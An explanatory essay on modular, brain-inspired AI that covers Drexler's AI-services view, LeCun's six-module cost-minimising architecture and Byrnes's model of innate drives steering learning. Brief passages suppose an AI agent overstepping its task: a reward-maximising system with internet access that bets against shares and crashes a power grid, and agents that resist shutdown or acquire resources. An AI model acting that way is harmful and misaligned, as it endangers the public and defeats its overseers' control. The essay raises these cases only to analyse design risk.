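# Brain-inspired modular AI that acts as a single goal-directed agent

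## Modules, agents and services

Modular artificial intelligence consists of parts, called modules, that each have their own function and a defined input and output. One module might turn a camera image into a list of objects, and another might turn that list into an arm movement. Engineers have often taken the idea from the brain, where some regions deal mainly with sight, others with movement, and others with coordinating the rest. Modular designs for neural networks go back at least to 1976. According to *Modularity is the Bedrock of …* (2026), a paper on modularity in brains and machines, their inventors hoped to capture the brain's design and speed up learning.

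Even if advanced AI consists of specialised parts, as the brain does, it would not necessarily be a collection of bounded services. A bounded service is a system that delivers a limited result for a given task, with limited time and resources, whatever its internal structure. An agent, by contrast, selects actions by how well their expected results serve an objective. If advanced AI does turn out to be a collection of bounded services, the case for many worries about AI systems that pursue goals of their own will be much weaker.

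The argument is missing a step, though. Its own example is the human brain, and humans pursue goals for decades, so specialised parts can evidently form a system that acts as a whole.

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, makes a similar inference in his essay *Orchestrating Intelligence* (2025). The essay describes large language models (programs that learn to predict text) that hand out work to smaller specialist models, and compares the large models to the prefrontal cortex, a computer's central processor and the prime contractor on an aircraft. Drexler expects general AI to arrive as an ecosystem rather than a monolith. But his comparisons suggest different arrangements, because a prime contractor buys from companies with their own owners and customers, while the prefrontal cortex shares a body with the regions it coordinates. Drexler bases most of his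 case on the cost of training and the structure of knowledge, and little on the brain.

### Three senses of "modular"

A household robot that clears up the kitchen might be modular in function, with one part that recognises objects, another that predicts what will happen if the arm moves, and another that picks the movement. It could have these parts even if the whole machine was trained at once, so that a dropped plate led to small adjustments everywhere. A division of labour can even develop during such training without being planned. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) cites a translation system in which a managing component sent fragments of each sentence to a few of several thousand small networks. The networks started with the same architecture and came to specialise in different aspects of grammar and meaning during training.

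A system can also be modular in how it is trained. The company could buy a vision module that a supplier trained on photographs, and train only the arm controller itself. The advantage is that engineers can then test or replace one part without changing the others. In the kitchen, however, the result is still one machine with one battery and one measure of success.

A different kind of modularity exists in deployment, as when a household rents object recognition from one firm and planning from another. Each service runs when a client calls it, returns an answer and stops, and a dissatisfied client can switch to a competitor. In *How Lumpy AI Services?* (2019), the economist Robin Hanson reads Drexler as describing this kind of modularity, with many narrow services, often from separate firms.

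Modular AI resembles a market of services only if its modules are deployed separately, and the brain gives no evidence for separate deployment, since parts such as the visual cortex don't serve outside clients. Even a system with separately deployed modules could be a single goal-directed agent, because the client could be a program that calls one service after another to achieve an objective.

### How modules choose an action

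Following the robot through a single decision shows how parts can serve one goal. The robot's objective is the quantity that its choices tend to raise or lower. Engineers call this quantity a reward if the system should raise it and a cost if the system should lower it. A cost is a reward with its sign reversed. In this example, the robot incurs a cost of 1 for every minute that a glass stays out of the cupboard and 40 for a broken glass. It is holding the last glass, and a wet patch on the floor lies between it and the cupboard.

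The actor, the module that proposes or chooses actions, proposes two plans, either carrying the glass straight across or mopping first. The world model predicts what will follow from the present state and each proposed action. It usually works on a latent state instead of predicting every pixel. This compressed internal description might keep the position of the glass and the wetness of the floor but omit the pattern of the tiles.

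Suppose the world model predicts that the direct route takes one minute and carries a 10 per cent chance of a fall that breaks the glass. The expected cost is 1 + 0.1 × 40 = 5. Mopping first takes two minutes and the walk takes one more, with no risk of a fall, so the cost is 3. Because the simulation has to stop somewhere, a learned module called the critic estimates the cost still to come. If it puts the future cost of leaving the floor wet at 2 and of leaving it dry at 0, the totals are 7 and 3, so the robot mops.

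In general, for a plan that passes through predicted states s₁ to s_H, the robot looks for the lowest value of

cost(s₁) + cost(s₂) + … + cost(s_H) + V(s_H),

where H is the number of simulated steps and V is the critic's estimate. All of this happens before the robot moves. It then takes only the first action, one pass of the mop, looks again and repeats the calculation, because the world model may be wrong. The wet patch may turn out to be cooking oil.

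The modules can learn through self-supervised learning or reinforcement learning. In self-supervised learning, the training targets come from the data itself. The world model receives a moment of recorded video and the action taken, then predicts the next moment, and training reduces the error. This requires no human labels or rewards. In reinforcement learning, the system learns from the rewards or costs that follow its actions. Suppose the critic estimates that a wet floor will lead to a future cost of 2, but the next minute brings a cost of 1 and leads to a state with an estimated future cost of 3. The better estimate was 1 + 3 = 4, so training moves the original estimate part of the way from 2 to 4. Training also makes the actor more likely to choose actions that turn out better than the critic estimated. After enough practice, the actor may choose well without simulating anything first.

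A world model that learned only from recordings contains no preference for tidy kitchens, and it would work equally well in a robot built to hide the glasses. The objective comes from the cost and the critic, and it governs the whole machine because they evaluate every plan. The computer scientist Yann LeCun has proposed an architecture in which six modules minimise one cost in roughly this way. By the definition given earlier, the robot is an agent but its vision module, working alone for a client, is not, though harder cases need finer tests.

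### Comprehensive AI services

Drexler wrote *Reframing Superintelligence* in response to a habit of equating very advanced AI with a single, self-improving agent. In his alternative, comprehensive AI services, a pool of services can together provide general intelligence, as long as the pool includes a service that develops new services.

Drexler uses "service" to mean a task performed for a client, who may be a person or another program. Services typically deliver "bounded results with bounded resources in bounded times". The standard example is a translation system, which might draw on deep knowledge of history, chemistry and psychology, but whose task ends when it has translated the text it was given. Acquiring more computers or preventing its own shutdown would not improve the translation and would waste resources.

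Drexler uses the example to challenge the philosopher Nick Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that a wide range of final goals would give an agent reason to preserve itself and gather resources. Drexler accepts this reasoning for goals of indefinite scope and duration, but not for tasks that end. He argues that stronger optimisation can even make a system safer. If the objective is limited in space, time and scope, and penalises resource use and side effects, then a better optimised system does less outside its task, much as a race car cannot carry a busload of passengers.

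These conditions do not include internal modules. A translator made of one undivided network can satisfy them. A robot with a dozen separate modules can still fail them, because the same modules could carry out a bounded task, such as "clear this table by nine, on one battery charge, then stop", or an unbounded one, such as "keep the house tidy from now on". Drexler values internal structure because developers can test components one by one and control what information reaches them. This makes bounds easier to impose, but developers still have to impose them, and Drexler never claims that internal modularity alone makes a system bounded.

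One reason to expect development to go this way is that AI research breaks down into tasks, such as designing training algorithms, searching for network architectures and testing products, that don't require universal competence. Automating them one at a time could speed up progress without any system that rewrites itself. Drexler also separates learning from performance. If N self-driving cars send their experience to a central developer, a given amount of experience accumulates in 1/N of the time, the training cost per car falls in the same proportion, and the developer can test each update before release.

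Separate services can also check one another, with one proposing a plan and another criticising it. Drexler uses this to argue against the assumption that any system of rational agents must amount to one big agent. There is no standard way to add up the preferences of several agents, and a client who can consult either of two competitors is not dealing with a single entity.

Hanson quotes the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, who expected a single agent trained end to end to outperform a structured collection of services at most tasks, once anyone could build one. Peter McCluskey, another reader of the report, imagined people checking each subtask of a search for a cancer cure, which might delay the cure by hours or months. He found the resulting incentive to use a unified agent "close enough to be unsettling". Hanson replied that firms face a similar choice between making and buying, and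 that efficiency has not led them to merge into a few giants. This is a fair point about whether services will be deployed separately, but it has little bearing on whether any one firm's product is an agent.

Drexler's scheme included agents from the start, as one class of product among others. His report uses "service" broadly enough to cover the planning and perception modules of a self-driving car, which serve the car's other components. A system can therefore consist of services and still be an agent, and Drexler stated that combinations of services could reproduce the behaviour of a unitary general agent. He warned that coupled services might develop agent-like behaviour that nobody intended. He also considered a reinforcement-learning system that is given internet access and told to maximise the money in certain accounts, which might bet against a company's shares and then crash a power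 grid. Drexler thought that general agents would probably arrive unless people actively prevented it, but he claimed that they are optional and that their practical value shrinks once services can do the same work.

Drexler went further in a 2023 retrospective, writing that dangerous superintelligent agents could arise fairly easily in a world full of such services and might prove impossible to prevent. His more recent essay, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, again allows that unified agents may be developed. It argues that drives such as self-preservation depend on design choices and the structure of tasks, and that high capability alone does not produce them.

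### What foundation models changed

The 2019 report's picture of specialisation has aged worst. Drexler found it implausible that witty conversation and skilful driving could best be developed in a single system, and wrote that abilities far from a system's task would be "reliably absent". A month after the report appeared, OpenAI published its first paper on the language model GPT-2, whose successors could translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions, all with the same network. Such systems are called foundation models. Developers train them once on very broad data and then adapt them to particular jobs.

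The objection that followed is largely about cost. If training a specialist from scratch costs C, then n specialists cost nC. If a foundation model costs F and each adaptation costs a much smaller sum a, the same n tasks cost F + na. The general model is cheaper once n exceeds F/(C − a), and an economy contains a great many tasks. Adapting a general model also changes what keeps a service bounded. A translator made this way may still be able to plan a journey or write a computer program, so its limits have to come from its instructions, permissions and further training rather than from a lack of other abilities. Services that descend from the same few models may also share the same faults, which would make them weaker checks on one another.

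Drexler conceded much of this in a 2023 retrospective. His report had envisaged specialised systems for specialised services, and language models had brought general agents closer than expected. But he also pointed out that a general model is easy to fit to a narrow role, so generality can make specialisation easier. In Import AI's *My agents are working. Are yours?* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark still credits Drexler with foreseeing that people would first meet powerful AI as a set of interacting services rather than as one inscrutable agent.

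Another argument for keeping specialists is that smaller models take less computation to train. In *Orchestrating Intelligence*, Drexler reasons that training computation grows roughly with the square of a model's size, because a larger model also needs proportionally more data. The computation that trains one model of 500 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) could therefore train 100 models of 50 billion, or 10,000 of 5 billion. The large general model would remain as the coordinator that decides which specialist does what. Drexler acknowledges the risk that a coordinator with very modest abilities could direct enormous AI resources.

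## LeCun's design: six modules that minimise one cost

Drexler's ecosystem has a coordinator that sends work to specialist models. Yann LeCun's architecture also has a coordinator, but the modules around it serve no outside clients, and they all help to minimise a single number, called the cost. *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022) is a position paper that described the design before anyone had built it. LeCun, then at Meta and New York University, claimed no priority for the ideas, almost all of which had appeared elsewhere, and wanted to show how they could fit together.

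LeCun starts the paper by noting that a teenager can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice, whereas a self-driving system that learns by trial and error may need thousands of attempts to discover that taking a bend too fast causes a skid. He thinks people need less practice because they already have world models, acquired largely by watching, that let them predict the skid without experiencing it. He wanted a machine that would learn in the same way and use its predictions to plan.

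### The six modules

The cost module has two parts, the intrinsic cost and the critic, which the table lists separately.

| Module | Input | Output | Learned or fixed | Brain counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Configurator | The task and signals from all the other modules | Settings for the other modules | Learning method left open | Prefrontal areas for executive control and attention |
| Perception | Sensor readings | Estimate of the present state | Learned | Sensory cortex and some association areas |
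| World model | A state and proposed actions | Predicted states | Learned | Parts of the prefrontal cortex |
| Intrinsic cost | A present or predicted state | How bad that state is | Fixed | Reward structures, including the amygdala |
| Critic | A present or predicted state | Estimate of future intrinsic cost | Learned | Prefrontal areas for reward prediction |
| Short-term memory | States and their costs | Stored states and costs, on request | Details left open | Hippocampus |
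| Actor | The present state and feedback from the cost | Actions | Learned policy plus a search procedure | Premotor cortex |

LeCun calls the brain comparisons somewhat speculative. His design borrows the brain's functions more than its anatomy. The world model, the critic and the configurator all have counterparts in the prefrontal cortex, so the boundaries between modules don't match the boundaries between brain regions.

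Suppose the kitchen robot from the earlier example is looking for a corkscrew in a cluttered drawer. The configurator adjusts the perception module to pick out corkscrews, so the state it produces omits most of the drawer's contents. The world model fills in what the sensors missed, such as the end of the corkscrew under a spatula, and predicts what will happen if the arm moves. The memory can keep a separate entry for each object or place, so when the robot carries a bottle from the kitchen to the dining room, it has to update only the entries for the bottle and the two rooms.

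The actor contains a policy, which goes straight from a state to an action, and an optimiser, which searches for a good sequence of actions. The designers write the intrinsic cost, the only part that LeCun explicitly says learning must not change. He reasons that a machine able to retrain its own basic drives could drift towards bad behaviour.

### One number from many drives

The cost module computes a single number for any state s. LeCun calls it the energy and describes it as the agent's level of discomfort:

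C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s)

IC is the intrinsic cost and TC, the "trainable cost", is the critic. Each is a weighted sum of smaller terms:

IC(s) = Σ uᵢ ICᵢ(s), for i = 1 to k

TC(s) = Σ vⱼ TCⱼ(s), for j = 1 to l

Each term in the cost adds a drive. For example, a robot might have intrinsic terms for dangerous heat, excessive force on its joints and low battery charge. LeCun also suggests drives that would help it learn or get along with people, such as curiosity, a preference for standing up, pleasure in human company and discomfort at human pain. The configurator sets the weights uᵢ and vⱼ, so the same machine can pursue different goals at different times.

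Because the cost is a weighted sum, drives can conflict while the machine still pursues a single objective. If two terms both have a weight of 1, the robot will accept a one-unit increase in the first to reduce the second by two units. The weights set these trade-offs, so no term automatically overrides the others, and the modules don't need a separate way to resolve conflicts.

LeCun lists four ways to give a machine its behaviour. Designers can program a particular response to a particular condition, write an objective and let the machine find actions that serve it, train a policy to copy an expert, or have the machine infer an objective from what experts do. He bases the design on objectives because a programmed response can fail when conditions change, while a machine with an objective can look for another way to meet it. This choice also makes the system an agent by the definition given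 earlier.

The cost module is inside the machine, whereas in most reinforcement learning the reward comes from the environment and the learner can discover the reward for an action only by trying it. LeCun's intrinsic cost is a known function of the state, so the machine can use it to score states that the world model has only predicted. A robot can therefore reject a plan that would end in a fall without trying it.

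### Reacting and planning

The machine can act in two ways, which LeCun compares to the fast and slow thinking described by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. In Mode-1, the reactive one, the perception module encodes the sensor reading x as a state, s[0] = Enc(x), and the policy turns that state into an action, a[0] = A(s[0]). Neither the world model nor the cost influences the choice. The cost module still scores the state and stores the result, and the world model can learn by predicting the next state and comparing it with the one that follows.

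A machine that could only react would have to try many versions of each action in the real world to improve, which LeCun points out is slow and potentially dangerous. It would need these trials because its actions affect its costs only through the outside world, which doesn't provide a gradient (a measure of how much the cost would change if the action changed slightly).

In Mode-2 the robot tries the versions in its world model instead. One round of planning has seven steps:

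1. The perception module estimates the present state, s[0], and the cost module computes and stores its cost.
2. The actor proposes a sequence of actions, a[0], a[1] and so on.
3. The world model predicts the states that would follow, one after another, using s[t+1] = Pred(s[t], a[t]).
4. The cost module adds up the costs of the predicted states: F = C(s[1]) + C(s[2]) + … + C(s[T]).
5. The actor looks for a sequence with a lower total. Steps 2 to 5 may repeat many times.
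6. The actor sends the first action, or the first few, to the motors.
7. The memory stores the states and their costs, which the critic can later learn from.

Engineers call this cycle of planning, acting and replanning model-predictive control, and its basic ideas go back to the 1950s. In the classical version, an engineer supplies the equations for the world and the cost, whereas LeCun's machine learns the world model and the critic.

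Gradients make step 5 efficient. Suppose a slightly higher driving speed would add 0.3 to the predicted battery cost and take 0.5 off the predicted cost of unfinished work. The net change is −0.2, so the actor raises the speed a little and repeats the calculation. For the effect of the first action on the cost two steps later, the calculation multiplies three sensitivities:

∂C(s[2])/∂a[0] = ∂C/∂s[2] × ∂s[2]/∂s[1] × ∂s[1]/∂a[0]

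The cost module provides the first factor and the world model provides the other two. Every module along the way must be differentiable, meaning that the machine can compute how a small change in the module's input alters its output. When a choice can't be varied in small steps, as when a robot must turn left or right at a junction, the actor has to use other methods, such as searching a tree of possible moves.

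The world is also uncertain, so the world model may have to predict several futures for each plan. If each step has k possible outcomes, t steps have kᵗ. Two outcomes per step give 1,024 futures after ten steps, so the actor has to leave most of them out. It can then choose the plan with the lowest average cost or, if the robot should avoid risks, also penalise a plan for the spread of its costs.

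### A robot with a low battery

Suppose the kitchen robot has a low battery and a sink full of dishes. Its intrinsic cost has one term for the battery and one for the unfinished task, and for now the critic contributes zero. The robot compares two plans over three predicted steps.

| Plan | Battery costs | Unfinished-task costs | Total with equal weights | Total with the task weight doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
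| Keep working | 1, 2, 4 | 2, 1, 0 | 7 + 3 = 10 | 7 + 2 × 3 = 13 |
| Recharge first | 1, 0, 0 | 3, 3, 2 | 1 + 8 = 9 | 1 + 2 × 8 = 17 |

With equal weights, the robot recharges because the total cost is 9 for recharging and 10 for working. If guests are due and the configurator doubles the weight on the task, the robot keeps working because the total cost is now 13 for working and 17 for recharging. The world model predicts the same states in both cases and each cost term gives them the same scores, so the weight alone changes the decision. For any task weight w, the total cost is 7 + 3w for working and 1 + 8w for recharging, so the robot keeps working when w exceeds 1.2.

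The robot's choice also depends on how far ahead it looks. If it simulated only two steps with equal weights, working would cost 6 and recharging 7, so it would keep washing up and incur the battery cost of 4 one step later. Three steps may also be too few. The first plan ends with clean dishes and a nearly flat battery, and the second with a full battery and some dishes left to wash. Neither total includes what happens next, which the critic should estimate.

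To train the critic, LeCun has the memory store triplets (τ, s_τ, IC(s_τ)), each consisting of a time, a state and the intrinsic cost of that state. The critic retrieves an old state together with the intrinsic cost at a later time, τ + δ, and training reduces the squared error

‖IC(s_{τ+δ}) − TC(s_τ)‖².

If the robot's intrinsic cost was 4 at ten past twelve, and the critic predicts 2 from the state at noon, the loss is (4 − 2)² = 4. Training then raises the prediction towards the actual cost. LeCun compares the intrinsic cost to pain or hunger, and the critic to fear or elation, which anticipate an outcome. He concludes that such agents will inevitably have an equivalent of emotions.

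This loss covers the simplest case, a cost at one later moment. A problem such as a flat battery lasts longer, and LeCun mentions versions that predict discounted future costs, which count for less the further away they are. The earlier kitchen calculation used the critic once, after the last simulated step, but LeCun's formula includes it at every step, so a cost that the critic foresees within the simulated period would be counted twice. Because some of the stored states come from simulation, the world model's mistakes can also end up in the critic's training data.

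### Turning plans into habits

Planning is expensive because the robot has to run its world model many times before it moves. LeCun therefore has the machine turn its plans into habits. It first plans in Mode-2 and finds a good sequence of actions, ǎ[0] to ǎ[T]. Training then adjusts the policy to reduce

D(ǎ[t], A(s[t])),

where D measures the difference between the planned action and the one the policy would have chosen in the same state. The trained policy can then produce a good action in a single pass. The process resembles the way a learner driver has to think about every gear change and an experienced driver doesn't. The policy can also supply a first draft for the planner to improve, which shortens the search. The idea has since reached working systems, and Balestriero (2026), in *LeWAM*, trained one model that can either act directly or plan.

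A robot can have many such policies, each for its own set of tasks, and run several at once. But a policy reflects the weights the planner used when it made the plans the policy learned from. If the robot learned to recharge under equal weights, doubling the task weight in the planner won't change that policy. The configurator has to adjust the policy as well, and LeCun gives it that role.

### Predicting states instead of pixels

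In 2022, LeCun thought that building and training the world model would be the main obstacle to progress in AI for decades. He proposed a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) for it, which predicts latent states.

LeCun objects to the obvious alternative, which is to train a network on video until it can predict the next frames pixel by pixel. He argues that most of the detail in a video, such as leaves moving in the wind or ripples on a pond, is unpredictable, and that a network would waste enormous resources on it. Text is easier because a model can assign a probability to every word in its vocabulary. *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) explains that nobody knows how to represent a useful probability distribution over all possible video frames.

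A JEPA has two encoders and a predictor. Let x be what the camera has seen so far and y what it sees next. The encoders turn them into latent states, sₓ and s_y, and the predictor estimates s_y from sₓ. Training reduces the prediction error

E(x, y, z) = D(s_y, Pred(sₓ, z)),

where z stands for whatever x cannot reveal. LeCun's example is a car that approaches a fork in the road. The latent states might record the car's position, direction and speed but leave out the trees and the texture of the pavement. Nothing in x shows which way the driver will turn, so z can be 0 for left and 1 for right. In planning, the predictor also takes the agent's own action as an input. LeCun sees no conceptual difference between z and an action, since the actor has to explore possible values of both.

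Scientists often make predictions in the same way. LeCun and Manyika give the example of the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, which relates the pressure of a gas to its volume, temperature and quantity. The law works because it leaves out the position and speed of every molecule, which nobody could measure.

The encoders could also give the same output for every image, in which case the predictor would never be wrong but would have learned nothing. LeCun calls this failure collapse and proposes four conditions to prevent it. The state sₓ should carry as much information as possible about x, s_y should do the same for y, s_y should be easy to predict from sₓ, and z should carry as little information as possible. The limit on z matters because a z as large as s_y could contain s_y itself.

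One way to enforce such conditions is to show the network mismatched pairs of x and y and train it to give them a high error. LeCun expects this to scale badly, because the number of mismatched pairs needed can grow exponentially with the size of the latent state. He prefers methods such as VICReg, which penalises any component that barely varies across a batch of latent states from different images. This rules out constant outputs. VICReg also penalises components that rise and fall together, since they repeat the same information.

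Ignoring details that are hard to predict can cause problems, because some of them may matter a great deal. It is hard to predict whether a glass will survive a knock, but a breakage added 40 units to the kitchen robot's cost in the earlier example. The four conditions favour keeping information in general, but they don't single out the information that affects the agent's costs. As a partial remedy, LeCun suggests adding outputs that must predict quantities known to matter for a class of tasks. Ignoring unpredictable details can still save a lot of computation. The survey *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) reports that a planner built on a JEPA took about 16 seconds per action, compared with about 4 minutes for pixel generation.

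### Plans within plans

LeCun stacks one JEPA on another because a robot can't plan a whole morning millisecond by millisecond. The lower level keeps more detail and predicts the near future, while the upper level drops detail so that it can predict further ahead. For example, a driver can't predict every movement of the steering wheel on a long journey but can estimate the arrival time fairly well.

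A cost links the levels. For example, the upper level's plan for a commute might require the traveller to be at the station by eight. No motor can execute this requirement directly, so it becomes a condition for the lower level. A cost term measures how far the lower level's predicted state is from satisfying the condition, and the lower level searches for movements that reduce this cost. The same step can repeat further down, from reaching the station to leaving the house to standing up.

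Each level thus has its own short-term target, but the targets come from a plan that minimises the top-level cost. In the basic version, the upper level finishes its plan before the lower level starts. LeCun would prefer to optimise both together, which makes sense because the upper level may set a target that the lower level can reach only at a high cost.

### What ties the modules together

A single cost function scores every plan. Because the modules are differentiable, the actor can use the gradient of this function to find changes to its actions that would lower the cost. LeCun also allows the gradient to pass back to the world model and the perception module for planning, reasoning and learning.

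Minimising C unifies the machine's behaviour, but the modules don't all learn by minimising it. The world model learns mainly by reducing its prediction error, the critic by reducing the squared error in its forecasts, and the policy by imitating plans. LeCun expects most of the machine's parameters to learn from prediction, with reward playing a relatively minor role. The modules need these separate training targets to be accurate. If the world model learned only to make C small, it could do so by predicting that everything will turn out well, and the actor would then choose actions using false predictions.

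The second source of unity is a single world model "engine", which the configurator sets up for each task. With separate models for cooking, driving and conversation, a machine might have to learn three times that unsupported objects fall. LeCun expects a general model of an environment to serve many tasks if the configurator changes a small part of it. This reasoning resembles the economic case for foundation models.

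Because all tasks share one engine, the machine can make only one complex plan at a time. It can still run several habits meanwhile, as a person can walk and talk. LeCun hypothesises that the human brain also has a single engine, somewhere in the prefrontal cortex, and that this is why people can consciously reason about only one thing at a time. In his design, the limit prevents two planners from giving the same body conflicting commands.

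### What the paper leaves open

LeCun acknowledged that he didn't know whether a stack of JEPAs could learn from video, or which method of limiting z would work best. He left the internal design of most modules unspecified and warned that using gradients to find plans might fail in practice. *VJEPA* (2026) describes the hierarchical version as a blueprint without a concrete training objective or learning algorithm. Researchers have since begun to develop these, and *H-JEPA* (2026) trains a hierarchy in which each level predicts in its own latent space.

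LeCun called his account of the short-term memory somewhat fuzzy. *The Missing Knowledge Layer in Cognitive Architectures for AI Agents* (2026) is harsher, describing the memory as an unstructured buffer with no rule for forgetting, no index by time and no way to consolidate what it holds. The complaint about time goes too far, since LeCun's memory stores a time with each state and can retrieve a state by its time. But the paper also points out that the design has no separate place for lasting facts. A robot would have to store its owner's name either in the weights of the world model, where it is hard to update, or in a memory meant for the short term.

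The largest gap is the configurator, which LeCun calls "the most mysterious" part of the proposal. It has to divide a complex task into subgoals and prepare the other modules for each one, and he leaves open how it could learn to do so. If someone asks the robot to host a dinner party, for example, the configurator has to work out that the robot should check the fridge before it lays the table. The planner can pursue these subgoals only after the configurator has identified them.

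The gap affects the claim that the machine has one objective. In the battery example, the configurator's choice of weight decided whether the robot recharged, so the configurator needs some standard for choosing weights. The current value of C can't be that standard, because a configurator that learned only to make C small could set every weight to zero and give every plan a perfect score. If a person sets the weights, part of the objective lies outside the machine. If the configurator learns to set them from some other measure of success, that measure is closer to the machine's real objective than C is.

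LeCun deals with part of this problem by restricting what the configurator may do. He allows it to adjust the weights on the intrinsic terms but warns that complex adjustments could make the basic drives hard to control, including any that serve as safety guardrails. He prefers to have it work through the critic, which can learn a temporary cost for a subgoal such as getting a nut onto a screw. This limits the damage a poor configurator could do but doesn't explain where the subgoals come from.

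### LeCun's statements since 2022

In slides for a July 2023 talk, LeCun (2023) still presented the same six modules, as a "Modular Cognitive Architecture for Objective-Driven AI". More recently, he has mostly emphasised the world model. In their 2026 conversation, LeCun and Manyika discuss a machine that predicts the next state from the present state and an action, then searches for actions that lead to a desired state. LeCun says that intelligent problem-solving needs one component to search for solutions and another to check them, which is roughly the division between the actor and the cost. He doesn't mention the configurator or the intrinsic cost, and he treats choosing the level at which to plan as a separate problem.

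In a September 2026 keynote, published in Chinese in Leiphone's *Yann LeCun 万字演讲* (2026), LeCun again recommends JEPA world models that predict the results of actions and plan towards goals. Working systems have mostly adopted this narrower version. According to *Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models* (2026), recent JEPA planners minimise the distance between a predicted state and a goal state over a limited number of steps. A robot with such a planner can try to make a kitchen match a picture of a tidy one, but it has no built-in reason to look after its battery.

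The clearest addition to the 2022 architecture concerns its coordinator, the configurator. *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* (Dupoux, LeCun and Malik, 2026) cites both and proposes a learning system with three parts. System A learns by observation, System B learns by acting, and System M switches between them. System M receives simple signals, such as prediction errors, uncertainty, pain and energy levels, rather than images or motor commands, and it controls which parts exchange data and which learn. During sleep, for example, an animal's brain shuts out most sensory input and replays memories, and System M could arrange something similar in a machine.

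System M's rules for when to explore, plan or act stay fixed throughout the machine's life, a point the 2022 paper left vague. Dupoux and colleagues concede that fixed rules may seem extreme, because people learn new ways of learning at school, but argue that such rules could still support learning from teachers and from imagination. They don't explain how the machine should divide a dinner party into subgoals. They call their proposal a blueprint and think fully autonomous, broad learning is probably decades away.

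Dupoux and colleagues also propose a different way to set the machine's starting point. In LeCun's 2022 design, the designer writes the intrinsic cost by hand, whereas in the 2026 scheme the designer writes a fitness function, which scores a machine's whole simulated life. An evolution-like search then looks for the starting settings of A and B and the fixed rules of M that score best. Each life provides only one data point, so the search might need millions of simulated lives. The designer would no longer have to write each drive, but the machine might pursue signals that only roughly match the fitness function. They compare this danger to addiction in animals, whose drives evolved because they usually helped reproduction but can still lead to harm.

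## Byrnes's model: a learning subsystem steered by innate drives

Evolution gave animals a counterpart to LeCun's intrinsic cost. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who became an AI safety researcher, has proposed a model of how a fixed set of innate reactions, such as liking sweet food and disliking pain, could give rise to an adult's long-term plans. He set it out in "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety", a series of posts first published in 2022 and revised in January 2026. The series is about future artificial general intelligence (AGI) that would learn and think the way the brain does.

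In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* (2026), Byrnes summarises his main claim that the brain learns from rewards and plans with a world model, and that every human desire, including the desire for justice, comes directly or indirectly from rewards that originate in the hypothalamus and brainstem. The hypothalamus is a small region at the base of the brain that helps regulate hunger and body temperature, and the brainstem connects the brain to the spinal cord. He offers the model as his own view and doesn't claim that neuroscientists agree on it.

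### What each subsystem contains

Byrnes divides the brain into two subsystems according to whether they must learn before they are useful. The learning subsystem starts without useful content and acquires it during the animal's life. The steering subsystem, which works from birth, holds innate reactions and sends reward and other training signals to the learning subsystem.

The learning subsystem includes the whole cortex, broadly defined to include the hippocampus and part of the amygdala. It also includes the striatum, a set of structures beneath the cortex, and the cerebellum at the back of the brain. *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* (Byrnes, 2026) gives the cortex and striatum as about 80 per cent of the brain's volume, the cerebellum as about 10 per cent, and the rest, made up of the hypothalamus, the brainstem and a few small structures, as under 10 per cent. Byrnes's claim that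 over 90 per cent of the brain learns from scratch depends both on these measured volumes and on his having classified each structure correctly.

Byrnes says that a part of the brain learns from scratch if its first outputs help the animal no more often than chance and become useful only through learning. An artificial neural network with random starting weights and an empty flash drive both fit this definition. Genes can still specify a lot of innate structure, including the learning rules, the large-scale wiring and how fast each area learns. Byrnes would even allow 50,000 different learning algorithms in 50,000 parts of the cortex, though he doubts that the brain works that way.

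The results of such learning can also look innate. Byrnes imagines a bird whose brainstem can recognize a good song but contains no instructions for singing one. The bird could find the song by trial and error, and every member of the species might end up singing much the same way. Conversely, the steering subsystem can change with experience without learning from scratch. In mice, a circuit in the hypothalamus increases aggression after repeated victories. Byrnes compares this to a counter in a computer program, which stores a number but doesn't build a model of the world.

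His evidence varies in quality. The hypothesis predicts that the cortex doesn't control a baby's eye, face, head and limb movements at birth, and some researchers report that this is so. But a three-month-old has already had about 4 million waking seconds to learn, and some learning may happen in the womb, so it is hard to tell which abilities are innate. Byrnes also argues that the cortex runs a broadly similar algorithm throughout. If so, its areas would learn jobs as different as vision and language, much as one type of artificial network can learn to produce text, images or robot movements.

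Another argument concerns the cerebellum's 50 billion granule cells, tiny neurons that mix incoming signals in many combinations. The human genome contains less than a gigabyte, or 8 billion bits. Even if all of it described these cells, that would be less than 0.16 bits per cell, so it can't list every connection. Byrnes infers that the fine wiring is partly random, in which case later stages have to learn which mixtures are useful. The calculation doesn't prove this, since a short rule can produce a lot of orderly wiring, but genetically identical fruit flies do differ in the wiring of a similar structure. Byrnes relies most on how many other facts he can explain by assuming the hypothesis, which will carry less weight with readers who reject his explanations.

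### Why the brain processes sights twice

A mouse that sees a dark shape expanding overhead runs away, because the shape may be a bird of prey. The reaction has to work the first time, so the mouse can't learn it by trial and error. Its genes must connect something that detects the shape to something that makes the mouse run.

Byrnes places the detector in the superior colliculus, a visual area in the brainstem whose innate circuits can detect an expanding dark shape and trigger the escape. He argues that it can't be in the visual cortex. If the visual cortex learns from scratch, some of its neurons may eventually represent expanding dark shapes, but which neurons do so will vary from mouse to mouse, so the genes can't specify in advance which ones should trigger the escape.

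The same reasoning applies to other senses. Taste signals, for example, go to both the cortex and the brainstem. Byrnes thinks an engineer should copy this duplication, because the cortex can learn to recognise almost anything, while the brainstem recognises a few things in a form that innate reactions can use. The neuroscientist David Linden, by contrast, has cited such duplication as an example of evolution's clumsy design.

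The steering subsystem has to reward or punish plans that the cortex makes, but the cortex represents those plans in patterns that genes could not specify in advance. Byrnes's solution is to place learned predictors between the cortex and the steering subsystem.

### How a slice of cake leads to a plan

Byrnes calls the source of plans the thought generator. It corresponds roughly to the cortex and combines the roles of an actor and a world model. A "thought" can be a plan, a memory or anything else the cortex is representing. The learned predictors, called thought assessors, are mainly in the striatum, and there may be hundreds or thousands of them. Each predicts one signal from the steering subsystem, such as the signal for a sweet taste, goosebumps or the release of the stress hormone cortisol. One assessor acts much like a critic by predicting valence, the brain's overall estimate of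 how good or bad a thought is.

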